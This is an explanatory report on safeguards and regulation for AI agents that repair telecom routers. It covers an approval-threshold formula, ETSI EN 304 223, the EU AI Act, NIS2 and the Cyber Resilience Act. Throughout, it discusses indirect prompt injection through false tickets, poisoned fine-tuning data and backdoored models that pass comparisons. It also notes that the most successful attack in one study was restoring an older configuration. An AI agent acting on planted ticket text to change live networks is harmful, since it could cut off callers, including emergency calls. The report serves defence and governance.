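One answer is to ask for approval only when a mistake would be hard to undo. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes a formula for this, designed for ordinary computer systems:

$$C=1-\frac{B}{B_{\max}}(1-r)$$

$B$ is how much of the system the action could affect, and $B_{\max}$ is the largest value of $B$ among the actions being considered. $r$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how easily someone can reverse this kind of action. If $C$ is at least 0.6, the action runs automatically; otherwise, a person reviews it.

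The paper gives restarts an $r$ of 0.10. A restart that affects as much as any other option scores 0.10 and goes to a person, but one that affects a quarter as much as the largest option scores 0.775 and runs automatically. This is a problem if every option would affect a lot. If the largest would cut off a whole city, a restart that cut off a quarter of the city would still run automatically.

Restoring an earlier configuration has an $r$ of 0.90, so it can never score below 0.90. On this score alone, it would always run without review. Yet restoring an older version was the most successful attack in the cloud study. An easily reversed action can still do serious harm before anyone reverses it.

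A narrower rule would suit the router better. The operator could approve one kind of repair in advance, which is restoring the latest configuration that ran for a week without a fault, on one router at a time. The router would undo the change unless the base stations reconnected within five minutes. A gate could check the configuration's history and the one-router limit against the operator's records, and any other change would wait for an engineer. The zero in NetInjectBench wouldn't carry over to this rule, because that gate required approval of the exact change. The operator would have to run its own test of the looser gate, with attackers trying to find a harmful change that fits the rule.

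## What do ETSI's standards for securing AI require?

ETSI published the European standard EN 304 223 in December 2025. Operators can use it as a checklist to find safeguards they have missed after building a policy gate, narrowing their agent's permissions and rehearsing rollback. Anyone who claims to follow it has to limit an AI system's permissions, test the system before use and log its actions. But it sets no minimum score for the system, so two operators could both meet the standard with agents of very different quality.

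### From a UK code to a European standard

In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall, who works at the UK's technology department, DSIT, traces the standard to the department's voluntary code of practice. DSIT wrote the code with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and based it on guidelines that the centre had published with the US agency CISA.

In April 2025 ETSI issued its own version of the UK's code as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It then had 13 principles, which break down into 72 more detailed ones (ETSI, 2025). National standards bodies reviewed and voted on a European version between September and December, and ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025. The national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it themselves and withdraw any conflicting standards. The news site Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the UK would soon update its code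 to match the European version.

Becoming a European standard doesn't make a document law. The standard's legal standing depends on the rules in the next section.

### "Shall" and "should"

In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. To claim conformity, an organisation has to meet the requirements but not the recommendations. According to ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a companion report of worked examples, organisations follow the recommendations except where they don't suit the system.

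The standard has 72 numbered provisions in five phases, from design to disposal. The table shows how many are requirements, how many are recommendations, and how many contain both.

| Phase | Principles | "Shall" only | "Should" only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Train staff about AI threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 15 | 8 | 3 |
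| Secure development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Inform and support users | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates; 12. Monitor behaviour | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 | 0 |
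| Total | | 45 | 23 | 4 |

About two thirds of the provisions are binding in some way. All six on the supply chain are requirements, but most of those on human responsibility (four of five), testing (four of six) and monitoring (three of four) are only recommendations. An operator whose agent can change a live network needs strict rules in these three areas.

### Which role does the operator have?

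Suppose the operator in the router example buys a general language model, fine-tunes it on past tickets and lets it restore earlier router configurations. ETSI defines a Developer as anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system, so the operator becomes a Developer by fine-tuning the model. It is also the System Operator, because it deploys and maintains the fine-tuned model. The company that sold the original model is also a Developer.

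The staff who control access to the tickets and keep them accurate are Data Custodians. There may be several Data Custodians if a contractor manages some of the data. The engineers in the operations centre are End-users, whom people in the other roles have to inform and protect.

Callers fit less neatly into ETSI's groups. The group called Affected Entities includes people who don't necessarily use the AI system themselves. Its definition covers people who are "not directly affected" by the system, which poorly describes a caller who can't reach an ambulance because the system failed. The only provision that mentions this group recommends supporting them during and after a security incident.

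An operator that holds two roles can easily neglect some duties. For example, a Developer that can't resolve a threat shall tell the System Operator, who shall tell the End-users. ETSI's guide cites indirect prompt injection as one such threat. Here, the warning has to pass from the team that trained the model to the engineers who approve its repairs. Since both work for the same company, nobody outside it will notice if the warning never arrives. Assigning each role to a named team would help.

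### Threats and permissions

Threat modelling means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. Under provision 5.1.3-1, the operator shall analyse threats and manage the risks. It should review the analysis regularly and include attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. Model inversion and membership inference are attacks on privacy. In model inversion, someone queries a model to learn what its training data contained. In membership inference, they query it to learn whether that data included a certain record.

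This list omits indirect prompt injection, the attack that matters most for an agent that reads tickets. ETSI names it in the standard's introduction but in none of the 72 provisions. Operators still have to address it, because provision 5.1.2-2 requires AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks. ETSI defines these as attempts to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which would include a ticket containing a false diagnosis.

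The guide recommends recording how likely and how severe each threat is, and ETSI's risk-rating method is one way to do this. The guide also recommends assessing threats from model features that nobody plans to use. For example, if an operator buys a model that can read images, it should consider what an attacker could do with a picture attached to a ticket.

One of the guide's examples could mislead a telecom operator. It rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a chatbot that helps with recruitment, but a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. An operator might treat tickets and logs as internal documents, even though customers and other outsiders write parts of them.

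The operator has to repeat the analysis whenever it adds or changes a setting, for example by letting the agent restore a second type of router. It then chooses controls based partly on their cost and on how much risk it is willing to accept. This is normal business practice, but callers bear much of the risk of a network failure and have no say in how much risk the operator accepts.

Provision 5.1.2-6, on least privilege, requires the operator to give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems and to assess the risks of those permissions. The guide suggests listing every connected tool with its permissions and asking a security specialist what harm the system could do with them. The specialist should also consider what would happen if the system used the tools in the wrong order or for an unintended purpose.

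The router agent's list might have three entries: reading alarms, reading router configurations, and restoring an earlier configuration. The specialist would probably worry most about the third, because an earlier configuration might lack a recent security fix. The operator could remove such configurations from the set the agent can restore.

This provision is a requirement, and it makes permissions match the system's purpose, but the operator defines that purpose. An operator that describes its agent as able to "repair any fault" can justify giving it write access to every router. The risk assessment ought to expose this, but the operator carries that out too.

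### When does a person have to check?

ETSI only recommends that operators make human oversight possible. But if they rely on oversight to reduce a risk, provision 5.1.4-3 requires them to "design, develop, verify and maintain" technical measures that make it work.

An approve button doesn't satisfy the word "verify" if the operator just assumes that engineers will use it carefully. The guide recommends regularly testing how accurately people judge the system's outputs, and designing screens that don't condition them to click "approve". In an operations centre, the operator could put known bad repairs among the real ones, as suggested earlier, and count how many the engineers reject.

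The guide also distinguishes two kinds of control. For actions with a low or moderate impact, such as booking an appointment, the system can go ahead and a person can cancel. For riskier actions, the system must wait for a person's approval. Restoring one router with automatic rollback might belong in the first group, while changing a firewall that carries emergency calls belongs in the second.

An operator can avoid provision 5.1.4-3 by running a closed loop and not counting human oversight among its controls. It would be ignoring a recommendation but could still conform. This flexibility makes sense for a radio controller that acts every 10 milliseconds, since nobody could approve each decision, but much less sense for a configuration change that could disconnect a town.

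### The bought model

The operator must assess the risks of any external component, including the model, and investigate the supplier. It should also make sure that the supplier follows the standard, and the guide advises asking the supplier for evidence of this.

Under provision 5.2.3-2, an operator that uses a component with little documentation has to be able to justify the choice in writing, for example by showing that nobody else sells an equivalent. Many language models could fall under this provision because their suppliers disclose little about the training data.

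In one of the guide's examples, a company finds a fraud-detection model on a public website. The model raises fewer false alarms than any other, but it has no documentation and its developer can't supply any. The company uses it anyway and records how it compared with the alternatives.

That record explains the choice but doesn't make the model safer, since a model with a backdoor can still do well in such a comparison. ETSI partly addresses this by also requiring a risk assessment and extra controls. A policy gate would be a good control because it doesn't rely on the model. The operator also has to share the documentation with its End-users, so the engineers would know that the model's origins are unclear.

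Provision 5.2.3-3 requires the operator to re-run evaluations on any released model it plans to use, rather than rely only on the supplier's published results. NetInjectBench found that the same safety prompt worked far better with one model than with another, which supports this rule.

ETSI doesn't specify which evaluations to run, and this provision doesn't clearly cover updates to a model already in use. ETSI separately recommends treating a major update as a new version and repeating the security tests. An operator should apply both provisions to every update from its supplier, so it needs the right to stay on the old version until it finishes testing. ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, that Developers support such checks by offering early access and separate versions.

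### Hashes and data sources

Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires Developers to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others. The operator can check that the file it downloaded matches the one the supplier released by comparing hashes.

The stated purpose of ETSI's provision on hashes is to let others verify that the components are authentic. A hash alone can't do this, because an attacker could replace both the model and the hash on the supplier's website and the check would still pass. The operator needs a signed hash, or one received through a separate channel. The provision also doesn't help if the model runs on the supplier's servers, because the operator has no file to check.

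An operator that shares the components of its fine-tuned model with others, such as a sister company abroad, has the same duty. It's less clear whether the duty applies when two teams in one company share them. Hashing the files, including any adapter, takes seconds, so it makes sense to do it even then.

Developers also have to record where they got public training data and how they used it (5.2.4-2). ETSI requires this because people usually discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of the download. If an operator later learns that someone tampered with a website in March, it can check whether it copied any manuals from that site that month.

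This provision covers only public data. The past tickets in the router example are private, but customers can add text to them, which makes them one of the easiest sources to poison. A more general provision requires an audit trail covering datasets, but listing the sources of fine-tuning data and feedback from engineers is only recommended. An operator should keep the same records for tickets as for public manuals, including who wrote each one and who confirmed the cause.

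### Testing before use

The operator has two testing duties because it is both Developer and System Operator. As Developer, it shall make sure the system has gone through a security assessment before releasing it to the operations centre. As System Operator, it shall test the system before deployment (5.2.5-2). One team could meet both requirements with a single set of tests.

ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills (5.2.5-2.1) but doesn't require them. Developers tend to test for attacks they have already thought of. An operator could meet the testing requirement by trying only the well-known injection phrases that failed in the cloud study, and would then miss the false explanations that succeeded.

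An outside tester might also miss the false explanations, especially without experience of network operations. But the tester would at least have a reason to look for failures, while the team that built the agent may be under pressure to launch it.

### Logs and recovery

The operator shall log what the system and its users do, so that it can investigate incidents and fix vulnerabilities (5.4.2-1). It should also analyse the logs for strange behaviour, but this is only a recommendation, so an operator could conform by collecting logs and reading them only after an incident.

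It isn't clear how much the log has to contain. A record that the agent changed a router at 2:30 a.m. is a log of a system action, but it doesn't explain why the agent made the change. The guide is more specific in its examples for a related provision on audit trails, where it recommends keeping every version of the system's standing instructions and recording which documents the retrieval software returned. Critical systems can use storage in which no one can alter a record once it is written.

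For a router repair, the operator would need the ticket, the telemetry the agent read, the procedure it retrieved, the model version, the tool call and the gate's decision. With these, an engineer could work out whether the model made a mistake, followed a false ticket or received an outdated procedure.

ETSI recommends, but does not require, the ability to restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1). Operators would probably need this ability anyway, because other provisions require a disaster recovery plan that covers attacks on AI, and a recovery plan that the operator has tested. It would be hard to pass a serious test of such a plan without a good version to restore.

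The guide's examples of a good state are backups of models, training data, instructions and retrieved documents. These restore the AI system but not the network that it changed. Suppose a poisoned ticket teaches the agent to restore the wrong address ranges, and it does so on 40 routers before anyone notices. Returning to last month's model stops the agent from damaging more routers, but those 40 still have the wrong ranges until someone corrects them. A telecom operator therefore needs one recovery plan for the AI system and another for the network.

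The operator also has to keep repairing faults while the agent is out of service. The guide describes a chatbot that switches to a second model if the first fails, or to fixed rules if there is no second model. An operations centre would more likely return to manual repairs, which works only if enough engineers still know how to do them.

### The main duties

The table lists the ten provisions most relevant to the router agent. The standard doesn't list acceptable evidence, and the guide doesn't cover how to verify conformity, which is the subject of a companion specification, TS 104 216. The last column is therefore a judgement about what evidence would be convincing, based partly on the guide's examples.

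| Duty | Responsible role | Binding force | Convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse threats and manage risks (5.1.3-1) | Developer and System Operator | Shall; regular reviews and AI-specific attacks are "should" | A dated threat model that covers false tickets and logs |
| Limit permissions and assess their risks (5.1.2-6) | Developer and System Operator | Shall | The agent's actual permissions, and a test in which routers refused forbidden commands |
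| Verify human oversight (5.1.4-3) | Developer, System Operator or both | Shall, if oversight is a risk control | The share of planted bad repairs that engineers rejected |
| Be able to restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1) | System Operator | Should | A timed rehearsal that restored both the agent and a router |
| Justify poorly documented components (5.2.3-2) | System Operator | Shall | A comparison with alternatives, a risk assessment and a list of extra controls |
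| Re-run evaluations of released models (5.2.3-3) | Developer and System Operator | Shall | The operator's own results for the exact version it plans to use |
| Publish hashes of model components (5.2.4-1.2) | Developer | Shall | Signed hashes, and a record of the check at each installation |
| Document public training data (5.2.4-2) | Developer | Shall; the source address and download time are "should" | A list of sources that links each one to the models trained on it |
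| Test before deployment (5.2.5-2) | System Operator, with the Developer's support | Shall; independent testers are "should" | A report of the attacks tried, the number of trials and every failure |
| Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | System Operator | Shall; analysing the logs is "should" | A past repair that an engineer reconstructed from the logs alone |

For most rows, a document would be enough to claim conformity, but a test would be far more convincing. For example, an operator could write a policy that limits the agent's permissions while the agent's account on the routers still has full access.

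### ETSI's other documents on AI security

ETSI's *Mitigation Strategy Report* (TR 104 222, 2024) surveys technical defences against attacks during training (poisoning and backdoors) and attacks on a finished model (misleading inputs, copying the model and extracting its data). For each, it separates defences that change the model from those that add protection around an unchanged model.

The parts on poisoning could help the operator check its tickets. ETSI cites a method that finds poisoned examples by using records of where data came from, which would suit tickets from several contractors. But much of the cited research dates from 2016 to 2020, before ChatGPT, and many of the studies concern image recognition. The report has no chapter on prompt injection. AIOpsShield and the policy gate are both defences of the second kind, but the operator would have to learn about them elsewhere.

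ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, published May 2026) applies to the computers and basic software that run AI in data centres or closer to the network's edge. Its requirements cover access control, encryption, audit records, resilience, and checks that nobody has altered the model or the software that starts the machine. It also specifies how to separate users who share AI chips. An annex links these requirements to EN 304 223.

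ETSI wrote this specification for the designers of such platforms, so an operator would mostly use it when choosing a supplier. It addresses the entry point that is hardest for attackers to reach but gives them the most control. A platform that met every requirement could still run a model that treats a false ticket as true, because that attack doesn't require altering the model.

The third document, TR 104 159, is about generative AI, which produces text or images. ETSI (2026) described the report as upcoming when it announced EN 304 223 on 14 January 2026, and published it that same month under the title *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (ETSI, 2026).

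According to the announcement, the report would apply the standard's principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. However, as a technical report, it can only inform and recommend, not set requirements. Most of it concerns deepfakes, spam, disinformation and copyright, with short passages on indirect prompt injection and on models that invent facts. Its remedies are to detect, report and remove harmful content. These suit a fake video better than a harmful router change, which may cut off calls before anyone can report it.

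### Why have one baseline for every industry?

The same few companies sell language models to telecom operators, banks and hospitals. If each industry wrote its own basic security rules, a supplier would have to prove similar things in several ways. Hall expects a common baseline to make it easier to write supplier contracts, assign responsibilities and produce evidence for audits. Small operators would especially benefit, because they have little power to make a large AI company answer their own lists of questions.

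There are also good reasons to leave out numerical pass marks. A pass mark needs an agreed test, but researchers don't yet agree on how to measure attacks on agents, so even the two sets of results for GPT-4o are hard to compare. Attackers would also learn from a fixed test what operators had prepared for, and developers could train their models to pass the test.

Standards also change slowly. ETSI took eight months to turn the text from a technical specification into a European standard, even though it changed few of the principles. AI companies released several new models in that time. A pass mark based on the models of April 2025 might have been too easy by December, but a requirement to test before deployment remains useful.

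Finally, the standard covers many kinds of system. A shopping chatbot and an agent that configures routers both need access controls and logs, but it would be unreasonable to hold them to the same failure rate. Telecom regulators or industry bodies can add stricter rules to the baseline.

### Where the standard falls short

These are good arguments for leaving numbers out of a general standard, but an operator still needs numbers from somewhere. Suppose one company's agent follows a false ticket in 1 per cent of trials and another's does so in half of them, and both companies analysed the threat, tested the agent and kept logs. ETSI requires systems to withstand attacks, but without a threshold, an assessor would struggle to prove that the second agent fails this requirement.

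Hall describes the provisions as "clear, testable requirements", which is true of some of them. For example, anyone can check whether a supplier published a hash. The "withstand" requirement is much harder to test, and so is the duty to protect confidential training data in a "proportionate" way.

The guide gives examples of more precise rules. In one, a company fixes critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours and moderate ones within 14 days. In another, a 20 per cent rise in fraud signals triggers an investigation. These figures are only illustrations, and each company would choose its own. An operator could set a similar rule, such as suspending the agent if engineers reject more than a certain share of its repairs in a week.

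Nothing in the standard or the guide is specific to telecom. The guide's four scenarios are a chatbot, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to a large model, and a small organisation that releases one openly. The router agent resembles the first two because it reads text from outsiders and runs on an adapted model. But none of the scenarios involves a change that could cut off the connection needed to reverse it. An operator would have to add its own tests for lost management access, failed emergency calls and mistakes repeated across hundreds of routers.

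Leaving independent testing optional is harder to defend than leaving out pass marks. Independent testing might be too expensive for a small charity with a chatbot, but ETSI could have required it only for systems that control critical infrastructure. The standards already apply some requirements only in certain circumstances, such as when human oversight is used as a risk control. An operator can currently write the threat model, choose the acceptable risk, run the tests and declare that its agent passed.

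The standard is also about security, so it barely covers mistakes an agent makes when nobody is attacking. An operator could meet all 72 provisions with a model that seldom writes a correct repair. The provisions closest to covering such mistakes are the requirement to withstand unexpected inputs and system failures, and the recommendation to check the logs to see whether models still produce "desired outputs".

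Provision 5.1.3-4 of the standard states that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after an operator has applied controls. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee behind the standard, was less cautious at its launch, saying that organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design. The research on planted text supports the provision, and even an operator that has met every requirement should plan for its agent to treat a false ticket as genuine.

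## Which laws and certification schemes apply?

Telecom operators in the European Union must follow the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, whether or not they use AI. The EU's AI Act adds stricter duties for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. A read-only assistant probably won't count as high-risk, but an agent that can change routing might, and the Act's wording can be read either way. The main certification schemes for telecom equipment don't test how an AI model behaves.

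### When is a system high-risk?

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 2 covers "safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure". Recital 55, part of the preamble that helps people interpret the Act, takes its meaning of critical digital infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, whose list includes public telecom networks. The harder question is what counts as a safety component.

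The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a set of amendments dated 8 July 2026, clarified the definition. A component counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new rule excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, efficiency or performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

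Recital 55 describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure itself but aren't needed for it to function. Its examples include a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. It excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these rules through examples. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The consultation closed on 23 June 2026. According to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the Commission should publish the final version before the duties start.

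According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft also treats a system as high-risk only if the organisation using it has been designated a "critical entity" under the resilience directive. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one operator and not at another. An operator doesn't have to tell its suppliers about this status, but it can require them to meet the high-risk rules when it buys a system.

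### Three systems tested against the wording

| System | Argument for high-risk | Argument against | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that reads tickets and suggests repairs | An engineer might follow bad advice | It can't change the network | Not high-risk |
| Agent that changes routing | A mistake could block emergency calls | Its purpose is to restore service, and routing isn't a separate safety system | Unsettled |
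| Tool used only to detect cyberattacks | A false alarm might lead staff to switch off equipment | Recital 55 excludes it | Not high-risk |

The European Commission's draft guidelines support the first answer. They list software that manages trouble tickets, predicts network load or answers questions about maintenance guides as having no direct safety function. They treat a tool that warns a power-grid control centre of a coming outage the same way, because the tool doesn't act by itself and a false warning wouldn't cause an outage.

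However, read-only access doesn't guarantee this result. One of the draft's six safety functions is to monitor and detect situations that may directly lead to physical harm. An assistant designed to detect failed emergency calls, like those at Optus, might have that function even if it can't change a router's settings.

The agent that changes routing is the difficult case. The reason for excluding the grid tool doesn't apply to it, because a wrong route can cause an outage and block emergency calls. The Commission's discussion of a traffic-control system strengthens this argument, because it counts obstruction of ambulances among the dangers that make a failure of that system a direct safety risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, another law firm's analysis, also concludes that the consequences of a malfunction can be enough to make a system a safety component.

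On the other hand, the draft says that network optimisation systems have no direct safety function. It also excludes software that forecasts power grid imbalances because the link to harm is indirect, even though a bad forecast could affect the electricity supply. A routing mistake causes harm only if somebody needs help during the outage and can't get through another way. If every system that could interrupt a phone call were high-risk, the category would include most network automation, which is hard to reconcile with the Omnibus's aim of narrowing the category.

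There is a strong case that an agent that can affect emergency calls is high-risk under the "failure" part of the definition. The case is much weaker for an agent that adjusts routes for video traffic within limits that protect emergency calls. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, an operator would be wise to prepare any agent that can affect emergency calls for the high-risk rules.

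The draft excludes a cybersecurity tool that watches a grid's communication network and alerts security staff, because it operates independently of the systems that control the grid. This exclusion applies to tools used solely for cybersecurity. If an operator also lets the tool reroute traffic after an equipment fault, it no longer meets that condition.

### Disagreement over the examples

Telecom companies have long argued that their uses of AI aren't dangerous. Two industry associations, GSMA and ETNO (2023), responded to a report by European telecom regulators by calling its six use cases "fundamentally low risk". The associations mentioned network planning, traffic management and fraud detection. That description may be fair for software that advises a planner, but it is less convincing for an agent that can write any command its tools accept.

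CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society group, warned that several examples in the draft guidance could lead to inconsistent application of the law. The electricity examples are hard to apply consistently because software that finds anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but software that finds anomalies for a human operator to check is not. A telecom assistant could fit either description.

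### Who has to comply?

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. An operator that builds and runs its own agent is both provider and deployer.

An operator can also become a provider by changing the purpose of a system it bought. Suppose a supplier sells a ticket assistant that isn't high-risk, and the operator gives the assistant write access to routers that carry emergency calls. If this makes the assistant high-risk, the operator takes on the provider's duties.

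Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must then share technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. But it has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An operator should therefore check its contract before connecting the assistant to a router.

The draft guidelines treat a product as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost any use and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones. Banning a high-risk use in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude it if the sales material promotes that use.

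National authorities supervise these systems. The EU's AI Office normally supervises a system when one company developed both it and the general-purpose model inside it. The Omnibus makes an exception for critical infrastructure, so a national authority would oversee such an agent even if Google or OpenAI had built all of it.

### What does Article 15 require?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, but it doesn't set a minimum score.

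In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A useful metric for the router agent would be the share of repairs that fixed the fault without breaking anything else.

Robustness means coping with errors, faults and unexpected conditions. The law lists backup systems and fail-safe plans as possible measures. For example, an agent might hand control to an engineer when two telemetry sources conflict. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs distort its later learning. This could happen if an agent trained on tickets it had closed.

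The cybersecurity duty in Article 15 covers attempts by outsiders to change what the system does, including data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't mention indirect prompt injection, but a false ticket that leads an agent to change a router fits the description. The law requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks.

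Other articles cover risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. The human oversight article, Article 14, is especially important for closed loops. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use and to interrupt it, but not that they approve every action. ETSI (2025) warns in TR 104 065, its gap analysis of the Act, that Article 14 may still keep some agents off the market. ETSI suggests that functional safety, the engineering discipline behind emergency shutdown systems, might allow reasonable oversight without a person in every loop, but it was still studying the idea.

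An operator could therefore meet EN 304 223 with a closed loop that nobody can interrupt in time, but still violate the AI Act if the system is high-risk.

### Can an operator assess its own system?

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system for critical infrastructure assesses its own compliance through a procedure called internal control. It confirms that its quality management system and technical documentation meet the Act's requirements, and checks that the system was designed as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system. If it later modifies the system substantially, it has to repeat the assessment.

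The Omnibus confirms that, within Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve a notified body, which is a government-approved outside assessor. An operator can still hire an independent laboratory to assess the router agent, but the AI Act doesn't require it.

The Act also classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that needs a third-party assessment under certain EU product laws, including the law on radio equipment. The Omnibus exempts such AI if the product needs that assessment only because of risks, such as radio interference, that don't affect health and safety. AI in a base station therefore won't be high-risk just because a laboratory has to check the station's use of the radio spectrum.

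Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of testing laboratories and certifiers. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, they question whether several of the Act's procedures suit AI. They argue that relying on older product laws leads to a classification that gives too little weight to risks specific to AI.

Self-assessment has practical advantages, since the operator knows its network and few outside assessors have tested agents on a telecom network. But the case for independent testing of critical systems also applies here, and the Act already involves outside assessors for some biometric systems.

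### When do the duties start?

The high-risk rules for critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The main reasons EU lawmakers gave for the delay were that the technical standards were late and that the national authorities had not been set up on time.

McCann FitzGerald explains that a high-risk system in use before 2 December 2027 stays outside these rules unless its design changes significantly, although systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For systems sold in several copies, the cutoff applies to the date the first unit of that type and model entered service.

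An operator could therefore launch its agent in November 2027 and avoid the new duties for a while, though it is less clear for how long. Replacing the language model behind the agent could well be a significant change, and suppliers release new models every few months. Giving the agent permission to change another kind of equipment might count too. An operator that avoided all such changes would end up with an old model, which may be easier to attack.

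### Does ETSI's standard satisfy the AI Act?

Following EN 304 223 doesn't create a legal presumption that a system complies with the AI Act. Only harmonised standards do that, and the Commission has to request them for a particular law and then cite them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, unless an authority shows otherwise.

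The Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies besides ETSI. Their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing the standards, and its fifth working group handles security. ETSI states in TR 104 065 that it isn't preparing harmonised standards for the Act, though its experts can attend the committee's meetings. EN 304 223 is a European standard, but it didn't come from the Commission's request.

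ETSI's gap analysis, published in May 2025, predates EN 304 223 but is still useful. It links the 13 principles of the earlier specification, TS 104 223, to articles of the Act. For example, it links designing for security to Article 15, managing threats mainly to the risk-management duty in Article 9, and human responsibility to Article 14. According to the analysis, ETSI's design principle is much more detailed than the Act.

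An operator could use these links to organise its technical documentation. A test report prepared for ETSI's EN 304 223 might also be evidence for Article 15. But ETSI cautions that the links don't guarantee full compliance with the law. The largest gap is accuracy, which the standard barely covers.

The draft harmonised standard on cybersecurity is prEN 18282. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted faster procedures to have the main AI standards ready by the end of 2026, but in July 2026 the Omnibus still described their preparation as delayed. Even a finished standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

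Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) asked for at least a year between the standards and the start of the duties, and for a single deadline of August 2028 for all high-risk systems. Connect Europe, formerly ETNO, represents large European operators. EU lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the duties start on 2 December 2027 even if the standards are late. In that case, each provider would have to decide for itself what "appropriate" means and defend its answer.

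### What does NIS2 require of operators?

NIS2 applies to an operator's whole service, so it covers a read-only assistant as well as an agent with write access. It replaced the security rules in Europe's earlier telecom code, according to *ETNO-GSMA feedback on draft implementing act under the NIS2 Directive*. Countries had until 17 October 2024 to put the directive into national law, but many missed the deadline, so operators need to check the law where they work.

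Article 21 of NIS2 requires security measures that suit the risk, including access control, backups, incident handling, staff training, supply-chain security and ways to check whether the measures work. Article 20 makes senior managers responsible for approving and overseeing these measures. Operators can use the access-control requirement to justify limiting an AI agent's permissions without a separate AI law.

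The directive also covers accidents, since an incident can be any event that compromises the availability of a service. If the agent restores the wrong address range and causes a severe outage, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, in most cases, a final report within a month after that notification.

A final report has to describe the likely root cause, so the operator needs logs that show what the agent changed and why.

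NIS2 is useful because it holds the operator responsible for the service, whichever supplier built the agent. It doesn't specify how to test a language model or set a limit on wrong repairs.

### What does the Cyber Resilience Act require of suppliers?

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. It lists network management systems as "important" products, along with routers and switches. A company that sells a management system containing an AI agent has to secure the whole product. The law generally doesn't apply to an agent that an operator builds only for its own use, because the operator isn't selling it.

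Makers must assess cybersecurity risks, ship products with secure default settings, control access and provide security updates. They must also list the main software components and normally support the product for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's high-risk rules.

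Based on the maker's risk assessment, a product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. This requirement is awkward for language models because indirect prompt injection is a well-known weakness that, as David C warned, may never have a complete fix. A maker could argue that the product as a whole isn't exploitable if a policy gate blocks every unapproved change. That argument would be much harder to make for an agent with unrestricted write access to routers.

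A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. It still has to meet the parts on accuracy and robustness.

The assessment may also be stricter than under the AI Act alone. The maker of a network management system can assess the product's cybersecurity itself if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards, common specifications or an accepted certification scheme, but otherwise it needs an outside assessor. The same rule applies even if the product is also a high-risk AI system for which the AI Act would allow internal control. An operator buying such a product may therefore get an independent security assessment that it wouldn't get for an agent it built itself.

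### What do telecom equipment schemes test?

Under the GSMA's Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), auditors examine how a supplier develops its products and handles vulnerabilities. Accredited laboratories then test individual products against 3GPP security assurance specifications, which cover base stations, core functions and other equipment.

The laboratories check things such as passwords, access rights, open network ports and known software flaws. They also send malformed messages to see whether the equipment crashes. These tests are valuable, since many of the core flaws that Lin and colleagues started from involved malformed messages. But a false ticket can be well formed, and testing whether the software can read it safely would not show whether an agent would accept it as true.

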